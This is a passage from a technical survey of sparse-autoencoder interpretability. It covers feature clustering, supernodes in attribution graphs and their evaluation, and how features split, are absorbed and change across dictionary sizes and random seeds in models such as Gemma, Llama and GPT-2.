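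In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for clusters of features in Gemma 2 9B that together represent a mixture. For example, a passage might be partly in the first person and partly in the third, and the model could represent the blend as a position inside a triangle whose corners are the pure cases. Levinson clustered 16,384 decoder directions and kept 13 clusters whose combined activity seemed to form a triangle or, in two cases, a four-cornered shape. When Levinson put random groups of the same sizes through the same tests, only three passed.

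The main test was whether the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in the cluster. Five of the 13 real clusters passed on at least one set of samples, and none of the three random ones did. This is weak evidence because there were only three random clusters. If five of the 16 clusters passed regardless of how they were made, all three random ones would still fail about 29% of the time. The difference at the screening stage, 13 real clusters against three random ones, is more persuasive.

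Two other tests did not separate real clusters from random ones. Text near different corners led to different next-token predictions in all 13 real clusters and all three random ones. Steering towards a corner scored 0.118 to 0.419 in the eight real clusters with usable labels, and 0.150 to 0.358 in the random ones. Only one real cluster, a group of six features related to grammatical person, scored above the best random cluster.

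### Predicting the effect of training data

Clusters can also be useful for predicting what researchers later measure. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) used them to forecast how a set of preference data would change a model. Each item in the data has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The paper clustered features because single SAE features were often too narrow to correspond to a behaviour, such as refusing a request.

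For each cluster of features that tended to be active on the same answers, the researchers calculated how much more often those features appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and used this difference to predict the effect of training. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and checked how the features in its own answers had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions about one kind of prompt at a time were less accurate (R² = 0.58), which the researchers expected because many of the prompt clusters covered only about 0.1% of the data.

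The clusters showed that the data often rewarded answers that went along with unsafe requests, a pattern that might have been hard to see in a list of thousands of separate features. This led to a prediction that training would make the model less safe, and the model's safety score did fall after this stage of training.

The clusters' predictive success is weaker evidence that they were the right clusters. If single features shift in predictable ways, averages over many other groupings would probably predict well too. The researchers also kept only effects that had the same sign in both halves of the data. This is a loose filter, since pure noise would pass it half the time.

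### When features lie on a curve

Temperatures, ages and years change gradually, and so do months and weekdays, but in a repeating cycle. In 2024 Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features by decoder direction and found a set that represented the days of the week as a circle. Such a group is real, but its members are parts of one continuous arrangement, so this is the kind of case where it is most likely to be wrong to infer from clusters that the model has categories.

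SAEs tend to split a circle among many features because they can use only a few at a time. Suppose activation vectors lie on a circle of radius 1 and only one feature is active at each point. A feature can reconstruct a point to within 0.1 only if the point is within about 5.7 degrees of the feature's direction. Each feature then covers about 11.5 degrees, so covering the circle takes 32 features. If two features could be active together, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart would reproduce every point exactly. The number of features therefore reflects the sparsity limit, and the 32 features shouldn't be read as distinct concepts. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this result for higher-dimensional structures.

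Clustering can then divide the circle again. For example, twelve features, one per month, might be spaced evenly at 30 degrees. Adjacent months then have a cosine similarity of 0.87, months two apart have 0.5, and opposite months have −1. At a threshold of 0.7, connected components returns a single cluster of twelve, while complete linkage returns no cluster larger than two. K-means with four clusters can return four arcs of three months. There are three ways to place these arcs, and one of them groups December to February, March to May and so on. Anyone labelling those clusters would call them the seasons.

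A silhouette score, a common check on cluster quality, would not expose the problem. For each feature it compares the average distance to its own cluster, $a_i$, with the average distance to the nearest other cluster, $b_i$:

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

The score is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 for a feature on a boundary. With distance defined as 1 minus the cosine, the four "seasons" have an average score of 0.57, although the circle has no gaps. Three arcs of four months score 0.55 and six pairs score 0.58, so the score is little help in choosing among these numbers of clusters. Repeating k-means from different starting points reveals more, because the boundaries can move by a month without worsening the fit.

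Real features don't always fall into neat clusters. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined how features responded to years. Many features responded to the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. 1987 therefore resembles 1977 in the first set of features and 1985 in the second, and no single division into clusters captures both similarities. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 features in Mistral-7B that responded to the names of months, and the 12 that contributed most to the representation supplied only 28% of the total activation.

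Similarity measures can also miss the connection between features on the same curve. A feature for Monday and one for Tuesday are rarely active on the same token, so ordinary co-activation treats them as unrelated. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted an Ising model, borrowed from physics, to the pattern of active and inactive features:

$$\log p(q)=\text{constant}+\sum_i h_i\,q_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,q_i\,q_j$$

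Here $p(q)$ is the probability of a whole activation pattern $q$. The entry $q_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't, and $h_i$ accounts for how common the feature is. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two features tend to activate together, or exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. A strongly negative coupling also counts as a connection, so features that activate one after another along a curve can end up in one group.

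One study compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and the probability that one feature is active given another separated the three sets best, while decoder cosine did not separate them. This failure may not be general, because nine features is a very small test and HDBSCAN did group weekday features by decoder direction in GPT-2 Small. Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group nobody had been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

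Interventions can test whether the model treats a variable as continuous. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the typical position for one value to that for another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. If the model had sharp categories, the probabilities should have stayed constant for a while and then switched. The smooth change is evidence against treating each cluster as a separate compartment, but it doesn't rule out categories, since a model can split probability between two distinct options.

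The driving model has two clusters for going straight, one for slow driving and one for fast, even though speed is continuous. Their labels come from the 50 scenes that activated each cluster most, which are probably extreme cases. The average speed in these scenes is about one standard deviation below the mean for the slow cluster and one above it for the fast cluster. The two clusters merge at the lower threshold of 0.20, which could mean that features for intermediate speeds connect them, but the turning clusters also merge with them at that threshold. Running the model on a series of scenes that differ only in speed would show whether activation shifts from one cluster to the other gradually or at a particular speed.

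## Groups of features as parts of an explanation

Even after pruning, the attribution graph for a short prompt can contain hundreds of features. To make it readable, researchers group features that seem to play the same role into supernodes and draw the links between the supernodes instead. In the Dallas example, the Texas features formed one supernode and the features that promote "Austin" formed another.

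A supernode only has to make sense for the prompt under study, whereas the clusters in the previous section came from whole dictionaries or large samples of data. For instance, Lindsey and colleagues grouped a feature for law and government in Texas with the Texas features. The feature's legal meaning mattered little for naming the capital, but it might matter more than the state in a question about a Texas court.

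### Grouping by hand

Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, according to Patel and colleagues. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives a similar figure of about two hours for someone with experience. At that rate, a study of 100 prompts would take 100 to 200 hours.

Researchers group features mostly by the text that activates each one most strongly and the words it directly promotes. They have no agreed threshold for how similar two features must be to share a group. In Gemma 2 2B's graph for the Dallas prompt, one feature responds to "capital" in the financial sense. A researcher could put it with the features for capital cities, give it its own group, or leave it out, and each choice produces a slightly different diagram.

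Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications". They fixed their groups and labels before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not redraw a group to fit a result. This makes their successful predictions more convincing, but another researcher might have drawn different groups that passed the same tests.

### When a group's score hides its members

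The simplest score for a supernode is the sum of its members' attribution scores, although this can count some influence twice if the members are in different layers.

Members' scores can also cancel out. If one feature has a score of 2 and another a score of −1.9, the group's score is 0.1 and it looks unimportant, although ablating either feature alone would change the output a lot. Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature in the Dallas graph that is active when "Austin" is the likely next word but makes the model less likely to produce it. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. A researcher who grouped features by the text that activates them could easily put this one with the features that promote "Austin", and their scores would partly cancel.

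The sum of a group's attribution scores can have the wrong sign. Suppose the target output is $y = \min(h_1 + h_2, 1) - h_3$, where the activations are 1, 1 and 0.8 and the baseline is zero. The first two features are redundant, and the third lowers the output.

| Features removed | Sum of their scores | Actual fall in the output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | −0.8 | −0.8 |
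| All three | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The summed score predicts that removing the whole group will raise the output by 0.8, but the output falls by 0.2. Putting opposing features in separate groups would make the third feature's role visible, but the redundant pair's score would still be wrong. Correcting that score requires measuring the effect of removing both features together.

### Grouping by inputs and outputs

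Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to group and label the parts of a graph automatically. Their experiments use neurons, but the method would work the same way on features. They begin with an attribution graph for each prompt in a set and keep the neurons whose scores exceed 0.5% of the target output, the sum of the five highest logits.

They then give each neuron an attribution profile with two lists. The input list estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The output list estimates how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next word. Both estimates are calculated by multiplying a value by a gradient, so they can capture influence from distant words and effects that pass through later layers.

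The usual evidence for labelling a neuron is more local. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time.

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists and, separately, of their output lists. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, which is zero if either similarity is zero. The final similarity is the average over the prompts in which both neurons appear:

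$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c\in C_{ij}}\frac{2\,a_c\,b_c}{a_c+b_c}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the set of shared prompts, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the input and output similarities on prompt $c$, with negative values set to zero. If both are zero, the term counts as zero.

Consider three neurons with these profiles:

| Neuron | Input list ("capital", "Dallas") | Output list ("Austin", "Texas") |
|---|---|---|
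| A | (0, 2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (3, 4) | (1, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

A and B have an input similarity of 0.8 and an output similarity of 0.6, so their harmonic mean is 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 1.4 = 0.69. A and C respond to exactly the same word, but their output similarity is −0.6 because C lowers the logit of "Austin". With an ordinary average, their similarity would be (1 − 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.2 and they might be linked, but their harmonic mean is zero.

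ADAG then applies spectral clustering to these similarities, and the researcher chooses the number of groups. Language models write several descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs. Another model predicts the group's profile from each description, and ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values.

### Do the groups hold together?

Arora and colleagues tested the clustering on questions about state capitals. They counted the pairs within a cluster that had opposite signs on every output, and they calculated silhouette scores.

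| Method | Opposing pairs, 16 clusters | Opposing pairs, 64 clusters | Silhouette, 16 clusters | Silhouette, 64 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary average, negatives set to zero | 1.3% | 0.5% | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Harmonic mean without normalisation | 1.3% | 11.7% | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| K-means on the joined lists | 14.4% | 10.3% | −0.06 | 0.02 |

ADAG nearly eliminates fully opposing pairs, partly because of the harmonic mean. Even with an ordinary average, spectral clustering avoids such pairs far better than k-means. The normalisation step, which favours clusters of similar size, also helps. Without it, clustering with ADAG's similarity measure puts many opposing neurons together at 64 clusters.

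The count also misses partial opposition. Two neurons that agree on four possible answers and disagree only on "Austin" don't count as an opposing pair, even though "Austin" is the answer the graph is meant to explain. Their output lists could still have a high cosine similarity.

The silhouette scores are low, which means that a typical neuron is only slightly more similar to its own group than to the nearest other group. Many neurons could therefore change groups without making the clustering much worse, so ADAG's groups are better understood as a convenient division of the graph than as separate parts that the method discovered.

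The automatic descriptions did well on eight groups that researchers had made by hand. For inputs, predictions based on them had an average correlation of 0.774 with the real values, compared with 0.779 for an expert's descriptions. For outputs, the correlations were 0.812 and 0.648, respectively. The comparison gives the language model an advantage because its score is for the best of 20 attempts.

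### Removing groups on the capital-city prompts

Removing a group tests its role more directly than a description score does. Arora and colleagues set the activations of each of 64 groups to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the next-word probabilities. On the Dallas prompt, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

Most removals changed little. Removing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Removing a group that promotes the first word of capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. On a similar prompt about California, removing the same group made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". On a prompt about Georgia, the model apparently already preferred "Georgia" to "Atlanta", and the removal raised "Georgia" from about 63% to 96.5%. With this group removed,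 the model still seems to identify the state but no longer gets from the state to its capital, as the two-step account predicts.

Other groups were less consistent. The "Los Angeles California" group should play the same role for Sacramento as the "Dallas Texas" group does for Austin, but removing it left "Sacramento" at 89.1%. Another group appeared to suppress southern capitals, and removing it raised "Austin" to 98.4%, as expected from its label. On the Georgia prompt, however, removing it lowered "Atlanta" to 26.6%, compared with about 34% after several removals that had little apparent effect. The group also suppresses state names, and on that prompt "Georgia" gained more from its removal than "Atlanta" did.

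A label can also be too narrow. In the larger model Qwen3 32B, removing a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1.0%. Arora and colleagues interpret the group as one for capitals in general, which fits the result much better than the label does.

Removing any single group of features, or doubling its activations, did not change Llama's top answer to 18 + 24. Many groups seem to contribute overlapping information about the sum, so the model can still answer correctly when one of them is removed.

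### When a score points the wrong way

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice. Chowdhury and colleagues had written 150 variants of the prompt and measured how often each produced a harmful answer. The rates ranged from 0% to 88.5%. ADAG sorted the neurons from all the variants into 20 groups.

The researchers calculated the correlation between each group's attribution score and the harmful rate across the variants. They then removed or doubled each group on the original prompt, sampled 50 answers and had a language model judge them. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful. The table shows four of the groups, labeled by their apparent roles.

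| Group | Correlation of score with harmful rate | Harmful rate after removal | Harmful rate after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects to safety | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Responds to a word in the user's complaint | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Deflects to medication safety | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |

The first two groups behaved as their correlations suggest, and their effects were unusually large. Removing any of the other 18 groups never raised the rate above 56%, and doubling any of them never raised it above 66%. This is good evidence that ADAG found two groups that strongly influence the behaviour. The "redirects to safety" result is somewhat less clear than it looks, because removing that group also made 21% of the answers incoherent, compared with 5% normally.

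The other two groups had higher scores on variants that produced safer answers, but despite this correlation, removing either group stopped harmful answers completely. None of the answers were incoherent, so the model had not broken down.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the harmful rate is $g(1-s)$, where $g$ is the model's tendency to give advice and $s$ is its caution. One prompt has $g = 0.5$ and $s = 0$, for a rate of 0.5. Another has $g = 1$ and $s = 0.8$, for a rate of 0.2. The second prompt is safer despite its higher $g$, yet setting $g$ to zero eliminates harmful answers on both. Arora and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the medication-reminder group, which seems to support following instructions in general.

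Another likely reason is that the attribution scores explain the logits for the first word of the answer, whereas the judge evaluates the whole answer. A group could strongly affect the first word without affecting whether the advice is safe. The correlations also rely on harmful rates from the earlier study, which used a different judge and found a rate of only 5.5% for the original prompt.

Removing a group moved the harmful rate in the direction its correlation implied for only 8 of the 20 groups. Many of the changes were small enough to be sampling error, so this count is not evidence that the correlations are worse than guessing. Doubling raised the rate for 17 groups, including many whose scores correlated with safer answers. Almost any disturbance to the model may therefore make it somewhat less safe on this prompt, so a modest increase is weak evidence about a particular group's role.

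The labels were also an unreliable guide to what the groups did. Doubling a group labelled "safety refusal trigger" raised the harmful rate to 66%, so amplifying groups with reassuring names to make the model safer could have made it more dangerous.

### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues used a simpler method, in which a language model groups features by their written descriptions. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature using five passages that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. It then forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. It is instructed to keep features that represent a concept separate from those that promote a word for it. Groups that suppress words also stay separate, which should prevent some cancellation if the descriptions are accurate.

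The method costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features. It found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 capital-city graphs. On 15 other graphs, its groups scored well against human-made groups in two tests. In one, a language model had to pick a group's member out of ten features, given a description of the group. In the other, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activate features in the group.

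| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct passages | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The first test favours the automatic groups, because the language model formed them from the same descriptions that the judge reads. People may also have used the links in the graph to form their groups, and this test does not measure those links. The comparison on passages is fairer, and in it the human and automatic groups did about equally well. Both did far better than random groups.

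Neither test measures whether a group explains anything, as the results for arithmetic show. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers with separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size, and Patel and colleagues looked for such mechanisms in Gemma 2 2B using about 200 addition prompts. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had a name that described a step in the calculation. About two thirds referred to visible tokens, such as a particular digit, and most of the rest to producing a number. These groups still scored 87% on picking features and 70% on picking passages, so they were coherent even though they left out how the model adds.

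The problem is partly that the method ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its links to other features. A feature active on the digit 6 may copy the digit or use it to work out the last digit of the sum, and the passages that activate the feature may not show which.

The grouping also depends on the choice of unit. On the capital-city prompts, the method placed 60.2% of transcoder features in groups but only 21.6% of neurons. For a question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons.

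Low-effort annotation is still useful for deciding which graphs to study. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished Wikipedia sentences, had a language model rate them, inspected ten by hand, and found two interesting ones. In one, the sentence described a highway following "the North", and the model completed it with "Fork". The graph contained groups for rivers, although the sentence did not mention water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The model may have been planning to name a river, but they did not test this with an intervention.

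### Grouping by responses to new prompts

Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, tests each feature on four or five new prompts about the same concepts as the original prompt. The method labelled one feature in Gemma 2 2B as promoting "capital". On the Dallas prompt, this feature was most active on "is", which might have suggested that it was a feature for that verb. On the new prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", and "capital" came next at all of these positions.

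Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles:

- It responds to one particular content word, such as "Texas".
- It responds to several related content words.
- Its activity is spread across the prompt, which may indicate a relationship such as containment.
- It is active on function words and promotes the content word nearby.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Researchers can trace every assignment to a threshold and change that threshold, but Birardi and Paulo did not measure how sensitive the groups are to these values.

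The researchers tested the groups by using them to swap one answer for another. For a prompt whose answer is Indianapolis, they suppressed the groups for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota, and the model's answer changed to the first part of "Saint Paul". They compared these swaps with two controls, one using random features matched for number and layer, and the other using the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence as the labelled groups. The second control matters because almost any method that selects influential features might appear to find meaningful groups.

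| Subject | Pairs tested | Labelled groups | Random features | High-influence features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Each percentage is the share of pairs for which the new answer appeared. The labels clearly identify features that can redirect the answer, and influence alone does not explain their success. But the researchers tried several combinations of groups and many strengths for each pair and counted the best result, so a single intervention planned in advance would probably succeed less often.

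Some of the success is also unsurprising, because one of the amplified groups may contain features that directly promote the new answer. Amplifying those features should make the answer more likely whatever happens earlier in the model. Swaps that change only the intermediate step, such as the state, are better evidence about how the model reaches its answer.

In three of the four subjects, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely produced the intended replacement. Suppressing the original answer is therefore weak evidence for a group unless random features suppress it less. Redirecting the model to a specific new answer is a much stricter test.

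Birardi and Paulo also compared their eight Dallas groups, which contain 458 features, with a public human annotation of 21 features in five groups. They used each set to try to change the answers for the 49 other states to Austin. The human groups did almost as well with far fewer features, succeeding for 38 states compared with 40 for the automatic groups. The high-influence control succeeded for at most 6 and random features for none. The human and automatic sets both relied on automatic groups to suppress the original state, so the comparison covers only the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin.

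### Grouping by the contexts that activate a feature

Features in one supernode often come from different layers, and their decoder directions are hard to compare because each layer has its own dictionary. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, instead compare the contexts in which features are active. They take the tokens that activate a feature most and weight each in proportion to its activation, with the weights summing to 1. They represent each token by concatenating its activation vectors from every layer, which puts features from all layers in the same space.

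The distance between two features is the lowest cost of moving one set of weights onto the other:

$$D(i,j)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,c(z_p,z_q)$$

Here $z_p$ and $z_q$ represent tokens that activate the two features, $c$ is the cost of moving between them, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from one to the other. Suppose one feature has half its weight on "Dallas" and half on "Houston", and another has half on "Dallas" and half on "Austin". If moving from "Houston" to "Austin" costs 0.4 and no other way of moving the weight has a lower total cost, the distance is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Two features can therefore be close even if they are never active on the same token, as long as their contexts are similar.

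Cao and colleagues grouped the features in 200 graphs and had a language model describe half of each group, then identify the other half among features from other groups. For graphs with 200 features in Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 64.0% with their method, compared with 55.2% for grouping by the cosine between decoder directions and 62.0% for grouping by the straight-line distance between them. For graphs with 50 features in GPT-2 Small, their method and decoder cosine both reached about 69%. Having a language model group the features was slightly less accurate on the small graphs and impossible on the large ones, which exceeded the model's context length.

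These scores again measure how easy the groups are to describe, and the method compares features only by their activations. If a feature that promotes "Austin" and one that suppresses it were active on the same tokens with the same relative strengths, the distance between them would be zero, and the method would have no basis for separating them. ADAG would give them a similarity of zero if their output lists pointed in opposite directions.

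### Clustering prompts by their attribution scores

Researchers can also use attribution scores to group prompts that rely on the same features. They list every feature's score for each prompt, then compare the lists by cosine similarity. Prompts with similar lists form a cluster, which may correspond to a particular behaviour.

Suppose a feature for cookery and a feature for continuing a sequence have activations of 3 and 1 on a numbered recipe, and 0 and 1 on a list of dates. On both prompts, the next number depends only on the sequence feature, with a gradient of 1. The activation lists, (3, 1) and (0, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.32, while the attribution lists are both (0, 1) and have a similarity of 1. Clustering by attribution therefore groups these prompts by what the model is doing rather than by topic.

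In 2023, Michaud and colleagues introduced a related method that clusters next-word predictions by the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. Marks and colleagues adapted the approach to SAE features and built a graph for each cluster. This lets researchers look for behaviours without first deciding what to study. One cluster contained sequences that increase step by step.

Cao and colleagues used these prompt clusters to look for groups of features that recur. They divided each graph into supernodes, then clustered features by how often they appeared in the same supernode. For increasing sequences, this produced one group that detects an opening bracket and another that continues earlier patterns. One feature in the second group was active on "03" when "02" had appeared earlier in the text.

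A group that recurs across many graphs is less likely to be an accident of one prompt. But the same distance measure produced every supernode, so the same mistake could recur in each graph, including putting opposing features together. To test whether the group's members work together, one could remove the group on new sequences and compare the effect with that of removing equally influential features.

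## How results change with the dictionary

Every attribution score and cluster depends on the features in the dictionary used. If researchers train a second dictionary on the same model, with more features or different random starting weights, they get a different list of features. The attribution graphs and clusters can therefore change even though the model has not.

### Splitting

Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the next and eleven in the largest. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask describe a weekday feature in a 768-feature dictionary for GPT-2 that became separate features for individual days in a dictionary of 49,152.

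Feature splitting can remove a cause from an attribution graph. Suppose a researcher keeps only nodes that score at least 0.5. A feature with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.6 scores 1.2, so it stays in the graph. If three features with the same decoder direction share that activation equally in a larger dictionary, each scores 0.4 and the cutoff removes all three. Grouping them before applying the cutoff restores the score of 1.2.

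Grouping works here because, with a zero baseline, the total score depends only on the vector that the features add together:

$$\sum_i f_i\,(\nabla F\cdot d_i)=\nabla F\cdot\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

SAE training favors using one active feature over three where one is enough, so split features are more often active on different inputs than on the same ones. Splitting then lowers each feature's average score. Suppose a weekday feature scores 1.2 on an even mix of prompts about Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. If it splits into one feature per day, each new feature scores 1.2 on a third of the prompts and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.4. A graph for a single Monday prompt still shows the Monday feature at 1.2, but it doesn't show that the model treats the three days alike.

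### Absorption

Absorption occurs when a general feature does not activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature represents the same information. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words starting with L that may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. The sparsity requirement encourages absorption, since it lets one active feature represent what would otherwise take two.

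*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) measured the effect in an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. The table shows how often the feature for the prefix "a" was active on inputs with each of four longer prefixes.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |

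The larger dictionary also had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", each active on 78% to 89% of the inputs with its prefix.

To see how absorption affects scores, suppose "lion", "lamp", "letter" and "lemon" are equally common and the target output depends only on the initial L. Without absorption, the L feature has activation 1 and score 1.2 on every word, while the lion feature has activation 1 on "lion" and score 0. With absorption, the L feature is inactive on "lion", and the lion feature has the score of 1.2 because its direction includes the L direction. In the graph for "lion", the model now appears to treat this word as a special case. The L feature's average score over the four words falls to 0.9, and ablating it no longer changes the output on "lion".

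Absorption also changes which features cluster together. If the two original directions are perpendicular and equally long, the similarities are:

| Measure for the L and lion features | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Direction similarity | 0 | 0.71 |

Clustering could group the features by co-activation only in the first dictionary and by direction only in the second. The features' scores on "lion" add up to 1.2 in both dictionaries.

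### What larger dictionaries add

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's canonical features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* defines a canonical set as unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). It tests completeness by stitching, which means inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checking whether the reconstruction improves.

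Bussmann and Leask added features from a 1,536-feature dictionary to their 768-feature one. They counted a feature as novel if its direction similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was at most 0.7. Adding a novel feature reduced the reconstruction error in 628 of 657 cases. Adding one of the others increased it in 598 of 879 cases, because the smaller dictionary already supplied most of that information, so adding the feature duplicated it. One novel feature responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only 0.35. In a graph built from the smaller dictionary, much of this feature's influence would probably end up in the error nodes.

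The paper on canonical units tested whether features are atomic by training a second, small SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger dictionary can therefore combine features as well as split them.

The paper uses three colours and three shapes to explain why results change with the dictionary. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so optimising for sparsity favours them when the dictionary is large enough. If the model's answer depends only on colour, the six-feature dictionary might give "blue" a score of 1.2 and "square" a score of 0. The nine-feature dictionary would give "blue square" a score of 1.2, which doesn't show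 that shape played no part.

### What changes with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder row and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this test in Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 32,768 features, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000.

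Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds in Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap fell with dictionary size and rose with training time, and ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in a second SAE responded to characters inside longer words, so a researcher with only the second SAE might never have found the first feature.

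Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Their criterion for a match was looser, since it required only a similar decoder direction.

The unstable features mattered less to the model. Removing a set of them from the reconstruction did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable features. The comparison used fewer stable features because unstable ones are active less often. Descriptions of the unstable features also mentioned word fragments far more often. High-scoring features are therefore probably more reproducible than the average feature, though a rare behaviour could still depend on unstable features.

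The unstable features differed individually between runs, but together they occupied similar regions of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs often learn different axes for the same region. This agreement is fairly loose, because the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space's dimension.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well before its features have stabilized. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features had a strict match in the reference dictionary. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%.

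### Carrying an ablation to another seed

Matched features may still have different effects when ablated. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports ablating features in two vision models, then separately ablating each feature's match from an autoencoder trained with another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. In three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. In the worst case, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed.

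Li could predict most outcomes from what the two features add at their own layer. With decoder directions of length 1, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the first feature's, is

$$1+r^2-2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is direction similarity, $\rho$ is co-activation and $r$ is the ratio of the features' typical activations. With $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, the result is 0.29, which is above the passing limit of 0.25 (the square of one half). So two features can be very similar by each measure and still fail. Predicting a pass whenever the result was at most 0.25 was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each combination.

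Replacing a feature with a group of features from the other dictionary worked only slightly more often than replacing it with a single feature. In the combination where 1,790 single matches passed, groups of up to eight features passed in 1,795 cases, and a weighted sum of every feature in the other dictionary passed in 1,852. Grouping can restore a split feature in the toy example, but in these dictionaries the activations of the available features often didn't add up to the original feature's activation.

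### Carrying a graph to another seed

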